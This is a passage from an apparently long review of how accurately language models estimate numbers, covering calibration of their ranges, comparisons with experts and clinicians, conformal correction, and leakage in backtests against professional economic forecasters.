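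When given the names but no example rows, the models had a typical error of 66% of the total being predicted. Their median R² was −0.335, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Without the names, the median R² was −13.4, so the names helped, but the predictions were still far from accurate.

With five example rows, however, every language model beat the three best conventional machine-learning programs, which had the same five rows but could not use the names.

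| Example rows | Language models, median R² | Conventional programs, median R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.346 | −0.081 |
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.846 |

The language models' advantage over conventional programs shrinks as the number of examples increases, because a conventional program can learn from a hundred rows what the language model learned in training. Hiding the names lowered the models' R² by 0.343 with five examples but by only 0.04 with a hundred. The models did comparably well on the six tables published after all five models' training had ended, so memory of the tables can't be the whole explanation.

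When Ma and colleagues attached the correct names to the wrong columns, nearly all of the benefit of having names disappeared, and names from an unrelated subject did slight harm. When they kept the names on the right columns but changed the scale of the numbers, about two-thirds of the benefit remained. This suggests that much of what a model has learned is how quantities relate, for example that a thicker beam breaks at a higher load, and that this still helps when the numbers are not on their usual scale.

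Ma and colleagues then used physical formulas to test whether models rely on the names of the inputs or on the numbers in the examples. They made the two inputs equal in every example. If the task is to predict speed, for instance, the examples might be 4 km in 4 hours and 7 km in 7 hours. The speed is always 1, so the examples don't show which number to divide by which. For 6 km in 2 hours, a model that uses the names will predict 3. If the two names are swapped, it will predict one-third. The models' answers did reverse in this way. The researchers next replaced some of the examples with ones that contradicted the names. The more of these they included, the further the answers moved towards the examples.

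For four of the five models, this shift was consistent with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining prior beliefs with new evidence. In simple cases, the result is a weighted average. If the prediction would be 10 from the names alone and 20 from the examples alone, and the names have a weight of 0.3, the combined prediction is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17. Each new example reduces the weight of the names.

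This may explain why GPT-4 overestimated survey effects. From its training, it could predict that a leaflet in favour of a tax should raise support for it, and that a moving story should have a larger effect than a dull one. But it had no measured effects from similar leaflets to indicate whether support would rise by 2 points or 10. A few such measurements in the prompt might replace the linear rescaling. The examples would have to be effects, because when Li and Ji gave their models answers from individual people, the models predicted answers better but effects worse. In machine learning, Bansal and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which records of past experiments improved the models' predictions of the gains.

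## Confidence intervals and stated confidence

An estimate that is 30% off does little harm if its user knows that errors of that size are normal. A workshop that expects a prototype to cost between $200 and $400 can set aside $400, while one that expects $290 to $310 may run out of money. To test whether stated uncertainty matches actual error, researchers ask for ranges and count how many contain the true value (coverage), or ask for confidence ratings and check whether more confident answers are right more often.

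### How narrow people's ranges are

Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked business students for ranges around quantities such as US egg production. The ranges were supposed to miss the true value only 2% of the time, but they missed it about 40% of the time. After the students received feedback on their scores and were urged to widen their ranges, the share of misses fell by about half, to roughly ten times the intended rate.

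*Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) examined why people are overconfident when they estimate ranges. Their ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how accurate their knowledge was. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow contains the truth only 39% of the time.

Part of the problem was that the width of people's ranges varied from one question to the next. Suppose a judge's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 grams, so an 80% range has to extend 12.8 grams to each side. If the judge's ranges alternate between 6.4 and 19.2 grams to each side, their average width is right, but they contain the truth 48% of the time when narrow and 95% when wide, or about 71% overall. Widening a range adds less coverage than narrowing it by the same amount removes, because an 80% range already contains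 the truth most of the time.

People were also less overconfident when they gave the low and high ends of an interval as answers to separate questions, and much less overconfident when they only had to choose between two possible answers.

### Models on order-of-magnitude questions

In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues ran a similar test on language models with a benchmark called FermiEval. Its 1,000 questions come from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One example is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). A model answers with two whole numbers, L and U, which give a range for the true value from 10^L to 10^U. The researchers asked for ranges at 90, 95, 99 and 99.8% confidence.

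Across the models, the 99% ranges contained the reference answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges hardly changed when the question specified a different confidence level.

| Confidence requested | Coverage of GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges | Coverage of ranges built from its token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

If errors follow a bell curve, a 99% range that contains the truth 65% of the time is about 36% as wide as it should be. That is close to Soll and Klayman's worst figure for people, though the questions were different and errors on Fermi questions probably have longer tails than a bell curve. The models were also small and cheap. Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Grok model and three openly available models, and all were overconfident.

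The last column of the table uses a different method to get a range from the same model. The researchers asked for a single whole number instead of L and U, and read off the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. They then collected the most likely numbers until their probabilities added up to the target. The resulting ranges had much better coverage, so GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote out. Their coverage still fell short of the target, and at 90% confidence they did worse than the stated ranges on the interval score, which penalizes width as well as misses. The method needs access to the probabilities of many possible tokens, and only OpenAI's model provided enough of them.

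### A theory of missing tails

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the perception tunnel. In their account, each time a model is asked a question, it uses only a slice of the probability distribution that its information supports, as if that slice were the whole distribution. The slice's position is random, but it always contains a fixed share β of the probability. A 99% range based on the slice would therefore contain the truth only 0.99 × β of the time.

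This would explain why asking for a higher confidence level raises coverage so little, since coverage can never exceed β. If β is 0.65, the theory predicts 64% coverage for a 99% range, which is what GPT-4o-mini achieved. For a 90% range it predicts 58%, but the model reached 63%, so the fit is only approximate.

The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to ask the model many times and combine the ends of its ranges. The lower end of a 90% range should sit at the 5th percentile of the full spread. If β is 0.65, the model's slice can start anywhere from the bottom of the spread to the 35th percentile. The model reports the point 5% of the way into its slice, which is 3.25 percentiles above the start, so its lower ends are spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles. The value that only 5% of them fall below is 5% of the way along that stretch, at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, which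 is the required 5th percentile. The same calculation works for any β.

The remedy assumes that the slices land at random across the full spread and that the full spread is right. Epstein and colleagues prove that the remedy works if their assumptions hold, but they give no empirical results for it. Anyone could test the first assumption by asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking whether the ends of its ranges move as much as the theory requires.

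### Conformal correction

A more reliable fix, called conformal prediction, uses past questions with known answers to work out how much wider the ranges should be. It doesn't require a theory of why the ranges are too narrow.

Suppose a model gives 80% ranges for the weights of nine meals, and someone then weighs the meals. Each meal's score is the distance between its true weight and the nearer end of its range, counted as negative if the weight is inside the range.

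| Meal | Range (g) | True weight (g) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300–400 | 350 | −50 |
| 2 | 200–260 | 250 | −10 |
| 3 | 450–520 | 560 | 40 |
| 4 | 380–460 | 400 | −20 |
| 5 | 500–600 | 690 | 90 |
| 6 | 250–330 | 325 | −5 |
| 7 | 400–480 | 505 | 25 |
| 8 | 150–200 | 210 | 10 |
| 9 | 600–700 | 640 | −40 |

Only five of the nine ranges contain the true weight. The correction takes these steps:

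1. Sort the scores: −50, −40, −20, −10, −5, 10, 25, 40, 90.
2. Multiply the desired coverage by the number of meals plus one, and round up if necessary. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. Take the 8th score in the sorted list, which is 40.
4. Extend both ends of every new range by that amount. If the model says 350 to 430 grams for a tenth meal, the corrected range is 310 to 470.

This works because the tenth meal's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the range widened by the extra 40 grams contains the true weight. This holds however bad the model's original ranges were, as long as the new meal is the same kind of case as the old ones.

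Epstein and colleagues used 500 of their questions to find the correction and the other 500 to test it. With the correction, coverage was close to the target at every level, and the average interval score fell by 25% for 90% ranges, 28% for 95% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges.

The corrected ranges may still be of little use. GPT-4o-mini's interval score for corrected 99% ranges was 109, measured in powers of ten. With nearly perfect coverage, a score that high means either the ranges spanned dozens of powers of ten or the few misses were about that large. A 99% correction also depends on very few questions. With 500 past questions, the fifth-worst miss determines the correction, and with fewer than 99 it can't be calculated.

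The method widens every range by the same amount, so ranges that were already wide enough become wider than necessary, while those for the hardest questions remain too narrow. The 80% coverage applies to all meals together and could be much lower for large meals alone. It is also not guaranteed for restaurant dinners if the correction was based on cafeteria lunches.

### Newer models forecasting the news

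Larger and newer models are better at this, but they are still overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about numbers that appeared in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in global silver supply. The models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 and had to give a 90% range for each number.

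The last column shows how wide each model's ranges were as a share of the width they needed, again assuming bell-curve errors.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges | Approximate share of the needed width |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 76% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 60% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 54% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 53% |

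Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, missed about twice as often as it should have. Newer generations of a company's models generally did better than older ones, so models released since then may miss less often.

The true results may be somewhat worse than the table shows, because some of the questions did not require a forecast. Two of the three examples that Qin and Andriushchenko print had answers that were already public. One was about how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, which they had set at $300 billion in November 2024. The other was about the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025, which newspapers reported that summer. A model can find such numbers with a search and give a narrow range around them.

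Coverage was lower for large numbers. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of the true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Coverage was also lower when a model had searched more often, at about 86% after one search and 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to harder questions needing more searches. If they are right, a high number of searches is a warning sign that a range may be too narrow.

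GPT-5.4's coverage was better when the prompt named a confidence level (75%) than when it only asked for a range (68%). More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's. The benchmark has no human forecasters, so we can't tell whether people would have done better on the same questions.

Another benchmark, *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), tests whether eight models' ranges contain the measured performance of algorithms. It asks each question in three wordings and averages the ranges, so that nobody can pick the prompt with the best results. Averaging is also useful in practice because it evens out the widths of the ranges, and uneven widths reduced coverage for Soll and Klayman's participants.

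### Predicting results in physics, biology and chemistry

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared how well experts and models knew which of their own predictions to trust. It used 405 questions about the outcomes of real experiments, drawn from papers published after 31 March 2025. Half were in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Experts and models had to predict each result from a description of the set-up and the measurements. Specialists spent 7,380 hours writing and checking the questions, at a cost of $336,000.

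About 40% of the questions were multiple choice and 32% asked for a written answer, which another model marked against a list of required points. The remaining 28% asked for a number. For those, the specialists set a range that allowed for the precision of the measurement, and any answer inside it counted as correct.

Some of these ranges are much easier to hit than others. One question asks how quickly the current in a light-sensitive electrode settles, and the accepted answer is 0.0022 seconds plus or minus 0.002, so the highest correct answer is 21 times the lowest. Another asks for the difference between two groups of rats on a tendon-healing score, and only answers from 4 to 6 points are correct. A third range was measured from the error bars on a published graph. An accuracy figure for the numerical questions therefore mixes very easy targets with hard ones.

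The 15 models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini; Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5; Gemini 3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.5 Pro; two Llama models; two Qwen models; and DeepSeek v3. None of them could search the web, because a search might have turned up the papers.

For the human baseline, Sehwag and colleagues recruited scientists who had not written any of the questions. Three-quarters had doctorates, and the published percentages are consistent with a group of 39. Each question went to someone in a matching field, though the matching was sometimes loose, since zoology appears among the specialties of the people who covered particle physics. The scientists answered each question twice, before and after reading background notes prepared by the question writers.

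| | Experts | Range across the 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20% | 15–25% |
| Multiple choice | 27% | 20–36% |
| Written answer | 22% | 11–22% |
| Number | 9% | 8–16% |

These figures are for answers given without the background notes, which raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average and the experts' by less than one. Neither the models nor the experts did well. Guessing on a multiple-choice question with three or four options and one correct answer would be right 25 to 33% of the time, so the experts' 27% shows almost no ability to predict. On the numerical questions, the experts got 10 of 112 right and the best models about 18.

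The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in each answer and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. Their ratings were more informative.

| Rating | Correct answers, by confidence | Correct answers, by feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 12% of 50 | 3% of 65 |
| 2 | 13% of 96 | 6% of 135 |
| 3 | 17% of 92 | 12% of 49 |
| 4 | 29% of 147 | 27% of 107 |
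| 5 (highest) | 30% of 20 | 76% of 49 |

With the background notes, the experts' accuracy at the highest feasibility rating was 80%. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the experts were well calibrated and the models were not, since the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

The experts' confidence was far less useful than their feasibility ratings. Even when they gave their answers the highest confidence rating, they were wrong 70% of the time, though this figure rests on only 49 questions. It is odd that two such similar questions gave such different results. In the example response that Sehwag and colleagues print, the feasibility rating comes after both rounds of answers. A repeat of the study could collect it before the expert starts work on the problem.

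The models also differed in how well their stated confidence tracked their accuracy. GPT-5.2 was right 8% of the time when it rated its confidence 2 and 24% of the time when it rated it 4, and nearly all its answers had one of these two ratings. Its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply than the experts' ratings did. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, rated its confidence 4 or 5 on almost every answer and was right about a quarter of the time at both levels. Some of the separation in GPT-5.2's ratings may come from recognising the type of question, because it was less confident about numerical questions, which were also the hardest. The same is true of the experts.

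Confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 can only show whether higher ratings go with more correct answers. Testing calibration in the strict sense requires percentages, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to a specific rate of correct answers.

### The probability of disease before and after a test

To interpret a test result, doctors need to know the probability of disease before the test (the pretest probability), which the result then raises or lowers. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2018 and 2019. They described four patients and asked how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the reference answers from published research.

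A fifth question needed only arithmetic. It asked for the chance that a person who tests positive has a disease, given that the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and about 50 others test positive.

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 the same questions 100 times each.

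| Case | Reference | Clinicians' median | GPT-4's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before an X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Pneumonia, after a negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 25% |
| Breast cancer, before a mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart, before a stress test | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart, after a positive test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
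| Urinary infection, before a urine culture | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive culture | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Arithmetic question, after a positive test | 2% | 95% | 2% |

The clinicians' errors were in the same direction in every case, so asking more clinicians would not help. The errors also affect treatment. After a negative X-ray, 73% of the clinicians would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia.

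Most of the error in the clinicians' mammogram estimates came from their starting probability. The median clinician went from 5% to 50% after a positive result, a 19-fold increase in odds (from 1:19 to 1:1). The research supports an increase of between 13- and 33-fold. If the clinicians had started from the correct 0.25%, the same increase would have taken them to about 4.5%, which is inside the reference range.

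For the stress test, both the clinicians and GPT-4 overestimated how much a positive result raises the odds of disease. It should raise them by a factor of about 2 to 2.7, but the clinicians' median estimates imply a factor of 21, and GPT-4's imply about 72. GPT-4's estimate before the test was more accurate than the clinicians', but it rose so much after a positive result that the final estimates were about the same.

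GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians in every case, both before testing and after negative results. Some of this advantage came from its more consistent estimates. For the urinary infection before the test, its median estimate was worse than the clinicians', but its average error was smaller (26 points against 32) because some clinicians gave very high figures. After positive results, GPT-4 was better in two cases, about equal in two and worse in one, which described a man with bacteria in his urine but no symptoms of infection. The question's wording suggested an infection, and some of the clinicians noticed that it was misleading.

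Five cases is a very small sample. The questions and reference answers had also appeared in a medical journal by April 2021, so GPT-4 may have seen them during training. If it did, it learned little from them about the heart and urinary cases.

A newer randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, scored clinicians' overall diagnostic reasoning instead of their probabilities. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they received an AI system's opinion before forming their own, and 82% when they received it afterwards. The AI system alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians who used it, so there is no sign that the clinicians added anything to the AI.

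### Weighting each judgment by its confidence

People can improve the accuracy of a model that outperforms them if they get some questions right that it gets wrong, and if both sides' confidence shows which of them to believe. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Luo and colleagues' neuroscience test, in which a judge picks the real abstract from a pair. It combined the answers of the neuroscientists in that study, who had rated their confidence from 1 to 100, with those of three sizes of Llama 2, which are now very old models. A model's choice was the abstract whose text was less surprising to the model, and its confidence was the size of the difference.

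Each judge's confidence counts as positive for choosing the first abstract and negative for choosing the second. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each judge from past questions:

probability that the first abstract is real = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b × (person's signed confidence) + c × (model's signed confidence)

Suppose the fitted coefficients are a = 0, b = 0.02 and c = 0.5. A neuroscientist picks the first abstract with a confidence of 80, and the model picks the second with a difference of 2. Then z is 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6, and the first abstract has a 65% chance of being real. If the neuroscientist's confidence had been 30, z would have been −0.4 and the chance 40%, so the combined prediction would have been the second abstract.

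The Llama models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a person improved all seven possible teams of models. The models tended to struggle with the same questions, which differed from the ones people found hard. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models because a model that is nearly always right gains little from a teammate. The benefit of adding a person may therefore have shrunk since then.

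The same idea works for numerical estimates, with each estimate weighted by one over the square of its typical error. If an engineer estimates a device's cost at $400 with a typical error of $100, and a model estimates $250 with a stated typical error of $50, the model gets four times the engineer's weight and the combined estimate is $280. But if the model's ranges are three times too narrow, its real typical error is $150. Assuming the two errors are independent, the combined estimate then has a typical error of about $122, which is worse than the engineer's alone. Weights based on the model's real error would give an estimate of about $354, with a typical error of about $83.

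| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | $100 |
| Model alone | $150 |
| Weighted by stated errors | $122 |
| Plain average | $90 |
| Weighted by real errors | $83 |

Trusting the stated errors gives a worse result than ignoring the model because the model is more overconfident than the engineer. If the engineer's ranges were also three times too narrow, the weights would be correct and only the stated uncertainty of the combined estimate would be wrong. The difference in overconfidence was large in the science questions, where Qwen 3 235B reported an average confidence of 4.7 out of 5 and was right 17% of the time, while the experts averaged 3.0 and were right 20% of the time. Weighting by raw confidence would have favoured Qwen on most questions.

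As with plain averaging, correlated errors reduce the gain. If the engineer's and the model's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the plain average would have a typical error of $109, which is worse than the engineer alone, and the best weights would reduce it only to $98.

A team with records of past estimates can measure each judge's real errors and use them to set the weights, much as the conformal method uses past misses to set the width of a range. Without such records, a plain average is usually safer, unless one judge is clearly much better than the other.

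Sehwag and colleagues found that models, like the experts, were right more often on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible to predict. A laboratory could therefore ask its scientists which outcomes are predictable, have a model predict those, and run experiments for the rest.

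## Backtests against professional economic forecasters

Setting weights from real errors requires long records of past estimates, and economics has some of the longest. Professional forecasters have recorded predictions of US inflation, growth and unemployment every quarter for decades. Researchers can therefore backtest a language model against the professionals over many past quarters, if they can deal with leakage.

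### The survey's median as an opponent

The usual human benchmark is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research launched it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of about 40 people from forecasting firms, banks, trade groups and universities. In the middle of each quarter, the panellists forecast 23 economic variables for the current quarter and later periods. Economists call a forecast for the current period, made before the official figure is out, a nowcast. Most panellists run quantitative models and then adjust the results with their own judgement.

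The median forecast from a panel of professional forecasters is hard to beat, since even the individual members have good data and a model. *LGB+* (2026) compares the forecasters' survey predictions with econometric and machine-learning models, and concludes that their judgement and up-to-date information give them an advantage when economic policy changes direction.

But the panellists also share errors. According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), individual forecasters tend to overreact to news while the consensus underreacts. Both can happen when only some forecasters notice the news. If it justifies raising an inflation forecast by 1 point, and 40% of the panel notices it and raises theirs by 1.5, the panel's average rises by only 0.6. This slowness hurt the panel's accuracy when inflation surged after the pandemic. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) finds that a neural network's forecasts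 were much more accurate than the professionals' while inflation was rising, though the professionals were better at anticipating its fall.

### PaLM and US inflation from 2019 to 2023

*Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, 2024) reports an early and influential backtest of PaLM, a Google model since replaced by Gemini. The prompt told the model to assume a given date, such as 15 February 2020, and to forecast US consumer price inflation for that quarter and the next four without using any later information. The dates matched the deadlines of the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2019 to early 2023.

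The researchers sent all the prompts in June 2023 and collected 509 answers for each date and horizon. They averaged the answers and calculated the mean squared error against actual inflation. They scored the survey's average forecast in the same way, so the comparison between the model and human averages was fair, except that the model's training data might have included information about the outcomes.

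| Year of the forecast | Survey | PaLM | PaLM at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 2020 | 3.94 | 2.95 | 4.83 |
| 2021 | 14.97 | 7.21 | 15.77 |
| 2022 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2023 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| All | 5.70 | 3.02 | 5.80 |

Overall, the survey's typical miss was 2.4 percentage points and PaLM's was 1.7. PaLM was better at every horizon except the current quarter.

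Most of this lead came from 2021. The totals in the table are consistent with 75 forecasts, and the 20 from that year account for about 77% of the gap. Inflation rose from about 2% in early 2021 to about 8% a year later, while the surveyed forecasters kept predicting a quick return to the Federal Reserve's 2% target. PaLM's forecasts returned to the target more slowly. Predicting a slow return will do well whenever inflation persists, even if the forecaster doesn't understand why it persists. At temperature zero, PaLM had no overall lead.

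Leakage could also explain PaLM's lead over the survey. PaLM reproduced the actual inflation figures closely when Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici asked for them directly. They argue that PaLM did not use this knowledge when forecasting, because its forecasts were often far from the actual figures. But a partial leak would also produce inaccurate forecasts. If, without leakage, PaLM's forecasts for 2021 had been as inaccurate as the survey's, moving each one 31% of the way to the actual figure would have produced its whole lead for that year.

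Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici also asked the model to pretend that it was January 2020 and say whether Queen Elizabeth II was alive, and it correctly said she was. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, warn that this kind of check may be too easy, since a model can probably recognise and exclude a famous event more easily than a monthly statistic. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici acknowledge that the model may have been trained on the data it was forecasting, and they describe their results as in-sample forecasts.

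### Simulated panels

Hansen and colleagues simulated the survey's individual members by giving GPT-4o mini a persona for each, based on the member's education, job and employer. The prompt also included the economic data available at the time and the median forecasts from past surveys. For 1999 to 2023, the simulated panel was generally more accurate than the real one at forecasting one to four quarters ahead, and about as accurate for the current quarter. Some of the gains were small. For the three-month Treasury bill rate four quarters ahead, the average miss was 1.15 percentage points for the model and 1.21 for the humans.

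Much of this accuracy came from the information in the prompt. When Hansen and colleagues removed the real panel's past median forecasts and the current data, the model's error for real GDP rose by 53% for forecasts four quarters ahead and more than sevenfold for the current quarter. The simulated panel was therefore partly updating the real panel's earlier forecasts.

The researchers then tested the model on the four surveys of 2024, which took place after its training data ended. The human median often beat the model's median, but the best simulated forecaster generally had smaller errors than the best human. The comparison of individuals is weak evidence, because the researchers picked the best on each side after seeing the results. Four surveys are also very few. If two panels were equally good, one of them would still win all four by luck one time in eight.

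Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, repeated the test on the European Central Bank's version of the survey. They had GPT-4o forecast euro area inflation, growth and unemployment as 2,368 different personas, for 50 survey rounds between 2013 and 2025. The model's median forecast was about as accurate as the human median, and it remained competitive in the six rounds after the model's training ended. The prompts included the central bank's latest press release and a summary of current data, so the forecasts did not depend only on the model's memory.

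The personas added almost nothing, as a hundred answers without any persona were just as accurate. The 2,368 simulated experts also hardly disagreed. For inflation in the following year, the typical standard deviation of their forecasts was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the human experts. As with the Delphi panels, this close agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

### What the models had memorised

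A model can only leak figures it has learned, so *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could recall economic statistics given only their names and dates. For 1990 to September 2023, the model's answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 percentage points for GDP growth. For the months after its training ended, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 percentage points. The model also recalled figures from recent years more accurately, and backtests often use those years.

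Recall varies between models and variables. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall quarterly inflation and unemployment fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but missed many of the swings in GDP growth. Its GDP figures mixed first published estimates with later revisions, even when the prompt asked for only one of them. Its answer for one quarter also seemed to drift towards the next quarter's figure when the prompt told it to ignore later information. Such a leak is hard to spot because the result looks like a fairly good but slightly inaccurate forecast.

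Hansen and colleagues also tested for recall and found the result reassuring. GPT-4o mini's error was 38 times as large when it recalled real GDP from memory as when it nowcast GDP from the data in the prompt. However, Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a failed recall test doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, since a different prompt might bring it out. The model may have learned that growth collapsed in a particular quarter without being able to state the level of GDP.

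### Instructions, false dates and masked names

Most backtests rely on instructing the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard information from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% afterwards, so the instruction made no visible difference, and 98% is far too high for genuine forecasts of GDP. After the model's actual training cutoff, its accuracy was only 40%, though this figure covers about five quarters and could mean two correct answers out of five.

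A less accurate result wouldn't have proved that the instruction worked either, because the model might have retained all its information about the outcomes and still produced the sort of forecast that people were making at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show formally that if a model has been trained on the outcomes, we can't tell from its outputs how well it would have forecast without them. The same applies to a model retrained to "forget" the outcomes, because it may only have learned not to output them.

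Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, give an example of how hard it is to tell whether a model forecast an answer or remembered it. Their prompt set the date to May 2005, supplied the current interest rate, growth and inflation, and told the model not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. It then asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later. Kimi K2 reasoned that the Fed would raise its rate of 3% by a quarter-point at each of its eight meetings, and answered 5%, which was exactly right. The reasoning is sensible, but a model that remembered the answer could have written it too.

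Their test compares distributions of forecasts rather than single answers. They ask the same question with the same statistics and information cutoff, but change the current date to one long after the model's release. If the model uses only the permitted information, its forecasts should have the same distribution for both dates. None of the models they tested passed. A model might react to a strange future date for some harmless reason, so a failure doesn't measure the size of the leak, but it does show that the forecasts depend on the date despite the instruction.

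A second version of the test checks whether a model benefits from background knowledge of the period, even if it hasn't memorized the outcome. The model may have learned a great deal in training, such as what officials said or which policies were under discussion. That background runs out soon after training ends, so a backtest can overstate future accuracy even if no outcome leaks.

Another approach is to mask names, dates and numbers so that the model can't tell which company or period it is reading about. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this on chief executives' opening remarks on earnings calls, where companies discuss their results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and the exact quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls. From one masked call, it correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018,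 apparently from mentions of production delays, a large overseas order and a change in tax laws.

Researchers have used masking to defend their results on company earnings. Crane and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which a language model predicted firms' earnings from anonymised accounts. Masking may work better on accounts than on a chief executive's speech, because accounts contain fewer verbal clues. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite another study in which altering the numbers in financial statements reduced models' accuracy to chance, which suggests that the models had been recognising the companies. A comparison with stock analysts would be much more convincing if it used earnings that companies announced after the model's training ended.

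### Models with dated training data

Some researchers think backtesting can be useful despite leakage. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric guide to using language models in research, argues that economists can manage the problem by choosing models and designing studies carefully. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes measuring the bias in a given study instead of trying to remove it. Leakage also poses little risk in some tasks. A model that copies the reported sales figure from an old document gives the same answer whether or not its training data covers later events, and a researcher can put that figure into an ordinary forecasting equation.

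The most direct way to keep outcomes from leaking into a backtest is to train a series of models, each only on text written before a certain year. Researchers use the 2010 model to forecast 2011, the 2011 model to forecast 2012, and so on. Economists already backtest statistical models this way. If every document's date is correct, no outcome can leak, and researchers get many years of results without waiting.

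The drawback of dated models is that they are small, because training a large model for every year would be very expensive. Eliseev and Seleznev write that the existing ones are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern models. If a dated model beat the survey, that would be good evidence that language models can forecast the economy, but if it lost, the reason might be its size, and we would learn little about GPT-5.

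### Forecasts made before the figures came out

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet avoids all these problems, but the evidence builds up slowly. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to predict US inflation, with a prompt much like the one used for PaLM. In October 2025 they also asked it for forecasts dated 2019 to April 2024, whose outcomes were already public. They compared its nowcasts with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which updates a statistical model daily.

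| Months forecast | When the model answered | Model's squared error | Cleveland Fed's squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 | Afterwards, within its training period | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | Afterwards, beyond its probable training cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | Live | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 |

Inflation was calmer in the later periods, so the ratios are more informative than the errors themselves. In the live period the model also got the direction of change wrong 54% of the time, compared with 15% for the Cleveland Fed. Its forecasts for the next 12 months hardly changed from month to month.

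The higher ratios don't show how much of the earlier accuracy came from leakage, because the model had no internet access or recent data and by June 2025 was forecasting from knowledge about two years old. Some individual answers are better evidence of leakage. When asked in hindsight to forecast inflation from May 2021, the model gave 8.6% for May 2022 in about one answer in six. The actual figure was 8.5%, although inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in the previous ten years.

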